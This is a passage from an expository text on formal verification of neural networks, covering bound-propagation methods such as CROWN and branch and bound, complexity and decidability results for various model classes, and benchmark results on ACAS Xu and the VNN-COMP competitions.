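For many units, these bounds determine which case of the ReLU applies. If z cannot be negative, the verifier replaces the ReLU with h = z, and if z cannot be positive, with h = 0. Units whose bounds lie on both sides of zero are called unstable, and only these can need a split. In the example, z2 lies between 0 and 1, so unit 2 is always active, and z3 lies between −1 and 0, so unit 3 always outputs 0. Only unit 1 is unstable, so just two of the eight combinations of cases remain before any search begins. Smaller input regions usually leave fewer unstable units, which is one reason local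 robustness is easier to prove than properties of the whole input space.

For the output, however, intervals give only the bound of 2 from the first section, because they ignore how the units depend on each other. Such errors multiply in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on digit-recognition networks with 256 units per layer by replacing a tighter method with intervals in part of the calculation. The output bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a network with four layers, and by more than 700 in one with six.

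### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. For an unstable unit with z between l and u, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the equation h = ReLU(z) with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, the three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's two line segments form two of its sides, and the third inequality gives the side that joins their outer ends. The triangle also contains points that the ReLU never produces, but it can be described without an "or".

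For unit 1, l = −1 and u = 1, so h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2. Substituting this into the output gives

y = h1 + x2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The bound falls from 2 to 1.5 because part of x2 now cancels, but it is still too weak to prove y ≤ 1.2. The calculation reaches 1.5 at the input (1, 1), where the triangle allows h1 to be 0.5 although the real unit outputs 0.

Ehlers gave these inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear conditions. He included the negated property so that the solver could ignore inputs irrelevant to a violation, and used the results to tighten the bounds on every unit. A SAT solver then chose the cases.

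The triangle is the tightest such relaxation for a single unit. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* points out that it is not the tightest for a layer of several units, because it ignores how they depend on each other. For example, the true maximum of ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1 is 2. But at the input (1, 0) the two triangles allow each unit to output 1.5, so the upper bound they give is 3.

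Linear programming solvers are slow on large networks and difficult to run on graphics processors (GPUs). CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, avoids these solvers by keeping only two lines for each unstable unit, one above the ReLU and one below it. It starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the inputs, as in the calculation that gave 1.5. The largest value of such a function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs when each input with a positive coefficient is at its maximum and each input with a negative coefficient is at its minimum.

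The upper line is the one from the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Which slope works best depends on the property. To prove that the maximum network's output is at least x1, the verifier needs a lower bound on y − x1:

y − x1 ≥ α·(x1 − x2) + x2 − x1 = (1 − α)·(x2 − x1).

The smallest value over the box is −1 with α = 0, which does not prove the property, and 0 with α = 1, which does. Proving that the output is at least x2, however, requires α = 0. The extension α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving them in the direction that improves the bound. It can stop at any time because every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound.

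### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too weak, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates new bounds for each. In the example it splits unit 1:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2, so y = x1 − x2 + x2 = x1, which is at most 1.
- If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0, so y = x2, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, and both bounds are below 1.2. This proves the property.

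DPLL(T) went through the same two cases. In a larger network, branch and bound can save far more work, because the verifier calculates bounds after each split and drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property. If it drops a case with 20 unstable units left, it skips about a million combinations. It has to check all 2^n cases only if the bounds stay too weak until it has split every unstable unit.

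Each split adds a condition, such as x1 < x2, that the bounds should take into account, but CROWN cannot fully use these conditions. Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1, so that all three units are unstable, and the verifier reaches the case where unit 1 is inactive and units 2 and 3 are active. No input belongs to this case, because unit 2 is active only if x2 is positive and unit 3 only if x2 is negative. The output formula for this case is x2 − (−x2) = 2·x2, which reaches 2 when x2 = 1. CROWN therefore gives a bound of 2, and no unit remains to be split.

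Wang, Zhang and colleagues solved this in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) by adding multiples of the split conditions to the bound. In the impossible case, −x2 is positive, so 2·x2 is at most 2·x2 + β·(−x2) for any β ≥ 0. With β = 2 this expression is 0, well below 1.2. The verifier tunes the β for each split and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, and fixed bounds on the hidden units, the result equals what a linear programming solver would get from the triangles and split conditions.

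The method is also much faster, partly because a GPU can process many cases at once. Wang and colleagues compared it with an older verifier that chose its splits by the same rule but used a linear programming solver for the bounds. On one image classifier, the older verifier examined about 1,000 cases per property on average, took 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36 per cent of the properties. The new method examined about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6 per cent.

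The choice of which unit to split also affects the number of cases and the running time. The rule in that comparison estimates how much each split would improve the bound. When Wang and colleagues switched to a rule that tests the most promising candidates before choosing one, the average fell to about 208,000 cases and 118 seconds.

A verifier can also split the input region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN cuts a box into smaller boxes and processes tens of thousands of them at once. The relaxation becomes more accurate as the boxes shrink. For the property y ≤ 1.2, cutting the original box into four equal squares leaves only the square next to (1, 1) unproved, with a bound of 1.25. Cutting that square in half completes the proof. But this method can never prove the property y ≤ 1, which is also true, because any box with a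 corner at (1, 1) gives a bound above 1. Splitting unit 1 proves it in one step. Splitting the input region also becomes impractical with many inputs, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2^784 boxes.

Current tools combine these techniques in different ways. On small networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed integer programming, which gives each unstable unit a variable that must be 0 or 1. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description by α,β-CROWN's developers of a newer step that removes parts of a region already known to be safe. This step cut the total running time by more than half on one type of control problem. NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T) but uses bounds to check the combinations that its SAT solver produces. PyRAT represents sets of values as zonotopes, shapes that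 record how several values depend on the same inputs. It splits inputs in small problems and units in larger ReLU networks.

### Looking for counterexamples

Bounds alone cannot show that a property is false. The triangle relaxation's bound of 1.5, for example, doesn't mean that some input gives an output above 0.9. Many verifiers therefore begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts at some input, moves in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns to the allowed region if the step went outside it. From (0.5, 0.2), where the maximum network outputs 0.5, the output rises only if x1 rises. A step of 0.6 leads to (1.1, 0.2), which is moved back to (1, 0.2). There the hidden units output 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so y = 0.8 + 0.2 − 0 = 1. This violates "the output is at most 0.9", and anyone can confirm it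 by running the network.

If the attack fails, branch and bound can still find a counterexample. After the split on unit 1, the output in one case is exactly x1, so the bound of 1 is the true maximum. The verifier can then find an input that reaches it, such as (1, 0).

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, shows roughly how far a verifier can get without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting doesn't explain the whole gap in proofs. Still, its simple attack found most of the known counterexamples, while most of the proofs needed more than one round of bounds.

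### Which methods are sound and which are complete

Interval bounds, the triangle relaxation, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound. They include every output the network can produce, so any bound they prove holds for the network, but they may also include outputs it cannot produce. None of them is complete, as the failed attempts to prove y ≤ 1.2 show.

Splitting the units can make a method complete. There are finitely many units, and once the verifier has chosen a case for each, the network is linear and the bounds can be exact. Reluplex and DPLL(T) with simplex are both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues proved the same for β-CROWN with splits on the units. They point out that CROWN with splits is not complete by itself, because it needs a linear programming solver to detect impossible cases like the one above.

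All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic to make Reluplex fast enough, and acknowledged that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

Some tools are not designed to be sound. SobolBox, which also competed in 2026, estimates the output range by sampling inputs and optimising from the best ones. The true range may be wider than the estimate, and its developer describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

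### What "unknown" and "timeout" mean

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as a function that takes a network, a box of inputs, a set of allowed outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the verifier could neither prove the property nor find a counterexample. An incomplete method can return this answer in a fraction of a second, and running it for longer may not help. A timeout means the time limit was reached before the search finished. A complete verifier might have settled the question with more time, though nobody can usually predict how much. Neither result is evidence that the property is false or nearly true.

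Wang and colleagues note that if a verifier stops early, the worst bound among its remaining cases is still valid for the whole region. If the search had stopped after cutting the box into four squares, it would have proved y ≤ 1.25.

The rules of the 2026 competition discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" and a timeout earn 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

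## Which properties can be decided, and at what cost?

A class of questions is decidable if a single program can answer every question in it correctly in finite time. Researchers measure how the program's worst-case running time grows with the size of the network and the formula. They call the class tractable if the time grows polynomially, such as with the square or cube of the size, and intractable if it grows exponentially, so that each extra unit of size can double the time. Questions about learned models range from tractable to undecidable, depending on the model's activation functions, arithmetic and number of inputs, and on the quantifiers in the formula.

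### Linear models

If every unit of a network only computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. Searching for a counterexample is then a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the house-price model from the first section, price = 50,000 + 2,000 × floor area, with areas between 20 and 200, the highest price is 450,000, at an area of 200. An upper limit on the price therefore holds exactly when it is at least 450,000.

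Bollig states this result for conditions joined by "and". A few "or"s add little computation, because the solver can run one linear program for each alternative. But if each of n inputs must be 0 or 1, there are 2^n alternatives, and the problem becomes hard even for a linear model.

Linear models also become hard to check when the weights are the unknowns. An engineer might ask whether some fault in the stored weights could cause a violation. With two layers, the output contains the product w2·w1·x, so the question involves multiplying unknowns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that such questions are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, which researchers believe is harder than any problem in the class NP, described below. The proof requires constraints that can force two weights to be equal,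 so the difficulty is unknown when each weight varies independently within its own range.

### Why ReLU networks are hard

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every question in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. The class coNP is defined the same way, but with certificates for "no" answers.

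Bollig shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete and deciding whether every input satisfies it is coNP-complete. A solver uses the same search for both questions. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but a proof that none exists may be very long. Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties of ReLU networks have no polynomial-length proof in any proof system.

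Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is in NP, using the natural certificate for a violation, the counterexample itself. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and nobody had shown that a counterexample could always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used a certificate that lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Once these states are fixed, a linear program can determine whether a matching counterexample exists. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a short solution, so every violated property also has a short counterexample. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so does the number of certificates to check, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many linear units the network has.

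To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, researchers translate 3SAT into it. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as

(X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ ¬X3) ∧ (¬X2 ∨ X3 ∨ X4).

Each bracket is a clause with three entries. The network receives one number per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of units, known as gadgets, compute each clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3).

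Here r1, r2 and r3 are the values of the three entries, and a negated variable contributes 1 minus its input. If all three values are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The network adds up the gadgets' outputs, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input of zeros and ones produces 3. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) produces 3, while (1, 0, 1, 0) fails the second clause and produces 2.

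The network also accepts numbers between 0 and 1, and this would ruin the translation. If every input is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gadget outputs 1, even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. A second gadget has to force each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

for a small number ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this excludes nothing. At x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, for example, both ReLUs output 0, which the requirement allows. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in a longer version of their paper, which still contained the gap about the length of counterexamples. Sälzer and Lange's own replacement is

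ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the gadget outputs 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The specification requires this output to be 0 for every input and the sum of the clauses to be 3. A fast method for finding inputs that meet such specifications would therefore solve 3SAT.

### One hidden layer is enough

One might hope that the difficulty comes from deep networks or complicated specifications. Sälzer and Lange proved that it doesn't. They merged all the gadgets into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it has 2n + m hidden units and computes

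y = (sum over variables of |x − 1/2|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3)),

where two ReLUs compute each absolute value. With all inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every clause holds. So y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The example formula has four variables and three clauses, which gives 11 hidden units and a target of 2. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) reaches 2, (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1, and 0.5 everywhere gives 0.

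The problem also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias must be 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

Checking a smaller region does not help either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, deciding whether the output never exceeds a fixed number is coNP-hard. This holds for any set of inputs that has some extent in every direction, including a tiny box around one image, so local robustness is as hard in the worst case as a property of the whole input space.

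### Few inputs

In these constructions, every variable of the 3SAT formula needs its own input. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* keeps the number of inputs fixed and lets the number of units grow. For a network with one hidden layer, the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

Each hidden unit switches between active and inactive along a straight boundary. With two inputs the boundaries are lines, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, so most of the 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units never occur. The network is linear on each region, so a verifier can solve a linear program in every one. With d inputs, the number of regions grows no faster than the d-th power of the number of units. This bound increases quickly with d, and with 300 or more inputs, 300 boundaries can produce all 2^300 regions.

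The same paper proves a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minima and then maxima. It warns that these networks can be easy to verify only because they are large. A deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces, and the lattice network that computes the same function may need exponentially more units.

In ordinary networks, the number of regions depends on depth as well as the number of inputs. A network with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer has at most about n^(h·d) regions. The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 units, so this bound is about 50^30, or 10^51. That is far below the 2 × 10^90 on/off combinations of their 300 units, but still far too many to check one by one.

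*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single input ever has a positive output, if the network's depth can grow without limit. A standard example shows how one input can lead to many cases. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into another copy produces two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Thirty layers with two units each give about a billion linear pieces.

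### Can anyone do better than visiting every region?

For a fixed depth, visiting every region takes roughly n^d steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. A better method might take 2^d·n steps. For 5 inputs and 300 units, that would be 9,600 steps instead of 2.4 trillion. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved by a method in which the number of inputs affects only a multiplier, not the exponent of n.

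In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Froese and colleagues showed that verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter method. They started from a problem that researchers believe isn't fixed-parameter tractable: deciding whether one can choose one person from each of k groups so that all the chosen people know each other. They translated it into a one-hidden-layer network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, so a fixed-parameter method for verifying networks would also give one for the group problem. Networks with more hidden layers can encode problems from higher levels of the W-hierarchy, which experts consider progressively harder in this sense.

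They also showed that no method is faster than visiting every region, except by a constant factor in the exponent. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

It is NP-hard even to approximate a network's maximum output to within any constant factor. Injectivity is a partial exception. For a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, a program can decide it in a number of steps equal to (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of the number of units. This advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. Input-convex networks, whose design guarantees that the output is a convex function of the input, are another exception. A program can compute their exact Lipschitz constant in polynomial time if it measures the distance between inputs as Manhattan distance.

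### Mixed quantifiers

So far, each question has needed only one kind of quantifier. Linear real arithmetic remains decidable with any mixture, and since a ReLU network translates into it, so does every property in Bollig's specification language. He proves this with automata, simple machines with finitely many states that read a string one symbol at a time:

1. Write every real number in binary as an infinite string, and place the strings for all the variables side by side.
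2. Build an automaton for each comparison. To check x + y = z, it only has to remember whether there is a carry.
3. Combine the automata. "Or" joins two of them, "not" swaps the accepted and rejected strings, and "there exists x" erases the string for x.
4. When no variables remain, check whether the final automaton accepts anything.

Applying "not" after an erasure can make the automaton exponentially larger, because the automaton has to guess the erased string, and reversing the answers of a guessing automaton can require many more states. "For all" means "not, there exists, not", so every switch between quantifiers can trigger this growth. Later work showed that, however many switches a formula of linear real arithmetic contains, the size of its smallest suitable automaton is at most doubly exponential in the formula's length.

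Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that each switch between quantifiers moves the problem up exactly one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and coNP. The bank applicant's question from the second section has one switch, because a solver has to find a candidate and then prove a "for all" statement about it. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that every method needs at least exponential time if the number of switches is unlimited.

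Surjectivity also switches from "for all" to "there exists", because every output value must have some input that produces it. A network with one output lets us avoid the switch. Its output changes continuously, so it takes every value if it can go arbitrarily far above and below zero, and both of these are "there exists" questions. With a single input, the solver only has to check the two ends of the graph, and Froese and colleagues list this case as solvable in polynomial time at any depth. With two inputs and unlimited depth, the problem is NP-hard.

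Grohe and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that evaluating a fixed formula takes polynomial time in the size of the network, in principle, because the running time is exponential mainly in the number of variables and quantifiers. Their calculation treats ReLU as a built-in operation. The estimate can't hold for networks of unlimited depth unless P = NP, since evaluating even the short formula "there exists an x such that F(x) > 0" is NP-hard for such networks. It agrees with the results above when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed.

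Formulas that multiply variables, which are needed to express straight-line distance, are still decidable. Alfred Tarski proved this in a report published in 1948. The running time of his method grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In the 1970s, George Collins developed a method with doubly exponential running time.

### Smooth activation functions

Tarski also asked whether his result still holds if formulas may contain the exponential function e^x. This is Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig's 2026 notes list as open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the answer is yes, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about how numbers and their exponentials can be related.

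Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz proved in 2023 that verifying certain smooth networks is equivalent to Tarski's problem. These networks can use ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and a logarithmic version of ReLU, η(x) = ln(1 + max(0, x)). A method that decides every first-order formula about such networks would settle Tarski's problem, and vice versa.

One direction is short. The sigmoid's output y for an input z satisfies y·(1 + e^z) = e^z, so a formula with exponentials can describe each unit. The other direction has to recover the exponential function and multiplication from networks that contain neither. A formula can run a network backwards by asking which input produces a given output, which provides the inverses of the sigmoid σ and of tanh. For r between 0 and 1,

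σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + η(r) = ln(r).

At r = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, or ln 0.5. For r of at least 1, η(r − 1) equals ln r. Inverting the logarithm gives e^x, and multiplication of positive numbers follows from x·y = e^(ln x + ln y). Formulas about these networks can therefore express every statement in Tarski's problem.

Verifiers can avoid the open problem by accepting a small tolerance. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that, with this tolerance, a solver can decide formulas with exponentials, sines and many other functions if every variable has a bounded range. The solver answers either "unsatisfiable", meaning that the exact query has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", meaning that the query has a solution once every condition is loosened by a chosen amount δ. It splits the region into boxes and discards those that its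 bounds rule out, as in branch and bound. It stops when no boxes are left or when a remaining box is so small that the tolerance covers the uncertainty.

A proof from such a solver is exact, but a violation it reports may not be real. The maximum network's output never exceeds 1 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1. A solver searching for an output above 1 with δ = 0.001 may report "δ-satisfiable" anyway, because some outputs exceed 0.999.

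### Decision trees and quantised networks

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, and gives an output when the input reaches a leaf. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. To check a property, a program goes through the leaves and looks for one that has a forbidden output and whose box overlaps the specified region. This takes polynomial time.

In 2016, Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete for random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. The translation from 3SAT is even simpler than for networks. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its entries in turn and outputs 1 at the first true one. For k clauses, the sum can reach k exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Intermediate input values don't affect this, because each tree tests only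 whether a value is above 0.5. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, because a program can try every combination of leaves. The same holds if the number of inputs is fixed, because the program can check every cell into which the thresholds divide the input space. For two inputs with 100 thresholds each, there are 10,201 cells.

Quantised networks store numbers with a small, fixed number of bits, often eight, to save memory and time. They have finitely many possible inputs, so every property is decidable in principle by running the network on all of them. For a picture of 784 pixels with eight bits each, that means 2^6272 runs. Finding a violation is NP-complete when the number of bits is fixed. A violating input can itself serve as the certificate, because its fixed-width numbers keep it short. Tarski's problem does not arise, because a sigmoid on eight-bit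 numbers is a table with 256 entries.

Verification can become harder when the specification language is richer. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a formula about strings of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe it is larger than NP. In the proof, the length of a number is written in compact notation, so a short formula can refer to very long numbers.

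### Models that read inputs of any length

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, between steps. If the sequences have a fixed length, a verifier can copy the network once for each step and treat the result as an ordinary deep network. With ReLU units, verification is again NP-complete. If the length is unlimited, Bollig proves that no program can always decide whether some sequence makes the output reach 1/2.

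The proof uses the hidden state as unlimited memory. A number p between 0 and 1 can store a string of bits. To append a 0, the network replaces p with p/2, and to append a 1, it replaces p with 1/2 + p/2. If p starts at 0 and the network reads 1, 0, 1, then p becomes 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. Exact arithmetic never loses a digit, so the string can be as long as necessary.

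The network then encodes Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter stands for a pair of bit strings, and the problem asks whether some word makes the two joined strings equal. Suppose a stands for 1 and 11, and b stands for 11 and 1. The word ab works, because both strings become 111. The network stores the first string as p and the second as q, and passes (p + 1 − q)/2 − 1/2 to a sigmoid output unit, which returns exactly 1/2 when p = q. For the word a, p is 0.5 and q is 0.75, so the output is below 1/2. For ab, both are 0.875, so the output is 1/2. A program that could always decide whether some word produces exactly 1/2 would solve Post's problem. A further step replaces the test that the output v is exactly 1/2 with the test that v·(1 − v) is at least 1/4, which is equivalent because the product reaches 1/4 only when v = 1/2.

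Limiting the precision makes the problem decidable. If each of n hidden units can only be 0 or 1, the network has at most 2^n states, and a program can explore them all. The same is true of any recurrent network that stores its state in a fixed number of bits.

For graph neural networks, too, some properties are decidable and others are not. These networks take a graph, such as a molecule, and repeatedly update each node using its neighbours. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023) proves that properties of networks that classify whole graphs are undecidable if the graphs can have any size and the node labels are rich enough. It also proves that properties of networks that classify single nodes are decidable if each node has a limited number of neighbours. For example, after two rounds of updates, a node's value depends only on nodes at most two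 steps away. If each node has at most three neighbours, there are at most ten such nodes, so the verifier has finitely many graph shapes to check.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, combine the positions of a sequence through attention, which weights each position by its relevance. Bollig notes that the general architecture can simulate any computer program if its precision and number of steps are unlimited, so no program can decide all its properties. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025) studies whether a transformer that accepts or rejects sequences accepts at least one. This is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, because rounding limits how finely attention can distinguish long sequences. Deciding it can still take a very large amount of computation, since some cases are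 hard for NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

A deployed language model has a maximum input length and fixed precision, so questions about its response to one input at a time can be decided by checking every input. This is impractical, since 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions give about 10^4699 inputs. The more usual robustness question allows small changes to the numbers that represent each token and treats the arithmetic as exact. Standard attention weights contain exponentials, so this question again involves formulas of the kind in Tarski's problem.

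### Costs by model and property

"Violation" in this table means the question whether some input violates a property made of linear inequalities.

| Model | Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Violation, conditions joined by "and" | Polynomial |
| Linear model with unknown weights | Can faulty weights cause a violation? | At least as hard as real polynomial equations, if weights can be forced to be equal |
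| Single decision tree | Violation | Polynomial |
| Tree ensemble | Violation | NP-complete; polynomial for a fixed number of trees or inputs |
| ReLU network, fixed depth and number of inputs | Violation | Polynomial, but the exponent grows with both |
| ReLU network | Violation | NP-complete, even with one hidden layer |
| ReLU network | Does the property hold for all inputs? | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | Formula with a fixed number of quantifier switches | One level higher in the polynomial hierarchy per switch |
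| ReLU network | Any first-order formula of linear real arithmetic | Decidable, at least exponential |
| Quantised network, fixed number of bits | Violation | NP-complete; PSPACE-hard for compact bit-string specifications |
| Network with sigmoid, tanh and logarithmic units | Any first-order formula | Equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem |
| Smooth network, bounded inputs | Violation, up to a tolerance δ | Decidable |
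| Recurrent ReLU network, fixed length | Violation | NP-complete |
| Recurrent network, any length, exact arithmetic | Does some sequence reach a given output? | Undecidable |
| Graph network, any graph size, exact arithmetic | Violation by a whole-graph classifier | Undecidable |
| Graph network, limited number of neighbours | Violation by a node classifier | Decidable |
| Transformer encoder, any length, idealised arithmetic | Does it accept any sequence? | Undecidable |
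| Transformer encoder, any length, fixed-width arithmetic | Does it accept any sequence? | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard in some cases |

### Worst cases and typical networks

Because the verification problem is NP-hard, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Incomplete verifiers such as CROWN can still be fast, and a complete verifier could still be fast on the networks that engineers train. The hardness proofs use networks whose weights were chosen to encode logical puzzles, and they don't show that training produces similar networks.

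The simplex method is a well-known example of this difference. Its standard versions take exponential time on specially built problems but are fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this with smoothed analysis. They showed that a version of simplex takes polynomial time on average when slight random noise is added to the numbers in any problem, even the worst one. The slow cases therefore depend on coincidences in the numbers, which the noise removes.

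*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard after random noise is added to every weight and bias of a neural network. The proof converts a logical formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. By a known theorem, it is NP-hard to tell formulas that are fully satisfiable from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum outputs for these two kinds of formula differ by at least m/30. The noise has a standard deviation of 1/2,048, and its combined effect grows more slowly with m than this gap does, so the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always right and took polynomial time on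 average after such noise would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider impossible.

Soltanalian's theorem concerns the worst-case starting network, with independent noise added to each weight. He states that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error on data, and the resulting networks may be much easier to verify or just as hard.

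## How large a model can current tools verify?

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks became a standard test for verifiers after Katz and colleagues used them in 2017. Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ and direction θ to an intruding aircraft, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases).

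One property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. In that case, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit:

∀ρ ∀θ ∀ψ ∀v_own ∀v_int ( ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1,145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ y_clear ≤ 1,500 ).

Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second, and all inputs stay within the system's operating ranges. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. Checking another property took 50 hours on a single network.

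Current tools can prove the property above in seconds. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, PyRAT did so for all 45 networks, taking 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, excluding start-up time. The competition's full ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 pairs of a network and a property, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. A new benchmark in 2026 tested whether the networks are monotone, and several tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its queries.

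### The competition results

In the competition, an instance is one network with one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. Teams choose between equally priced cloud computers with either 64 virtual processors and no GPU or fewer processors and one GPU. The results therefore show what a verifier can do in minutes on one machine, and a large computing cluster might settle more instances.

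Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, though one withdrew during the evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,181 of 3,448 instances across 25 benchmarks, or 92 per cent. In 2026 there were 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,409 of 3,618 instances, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 3,340. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

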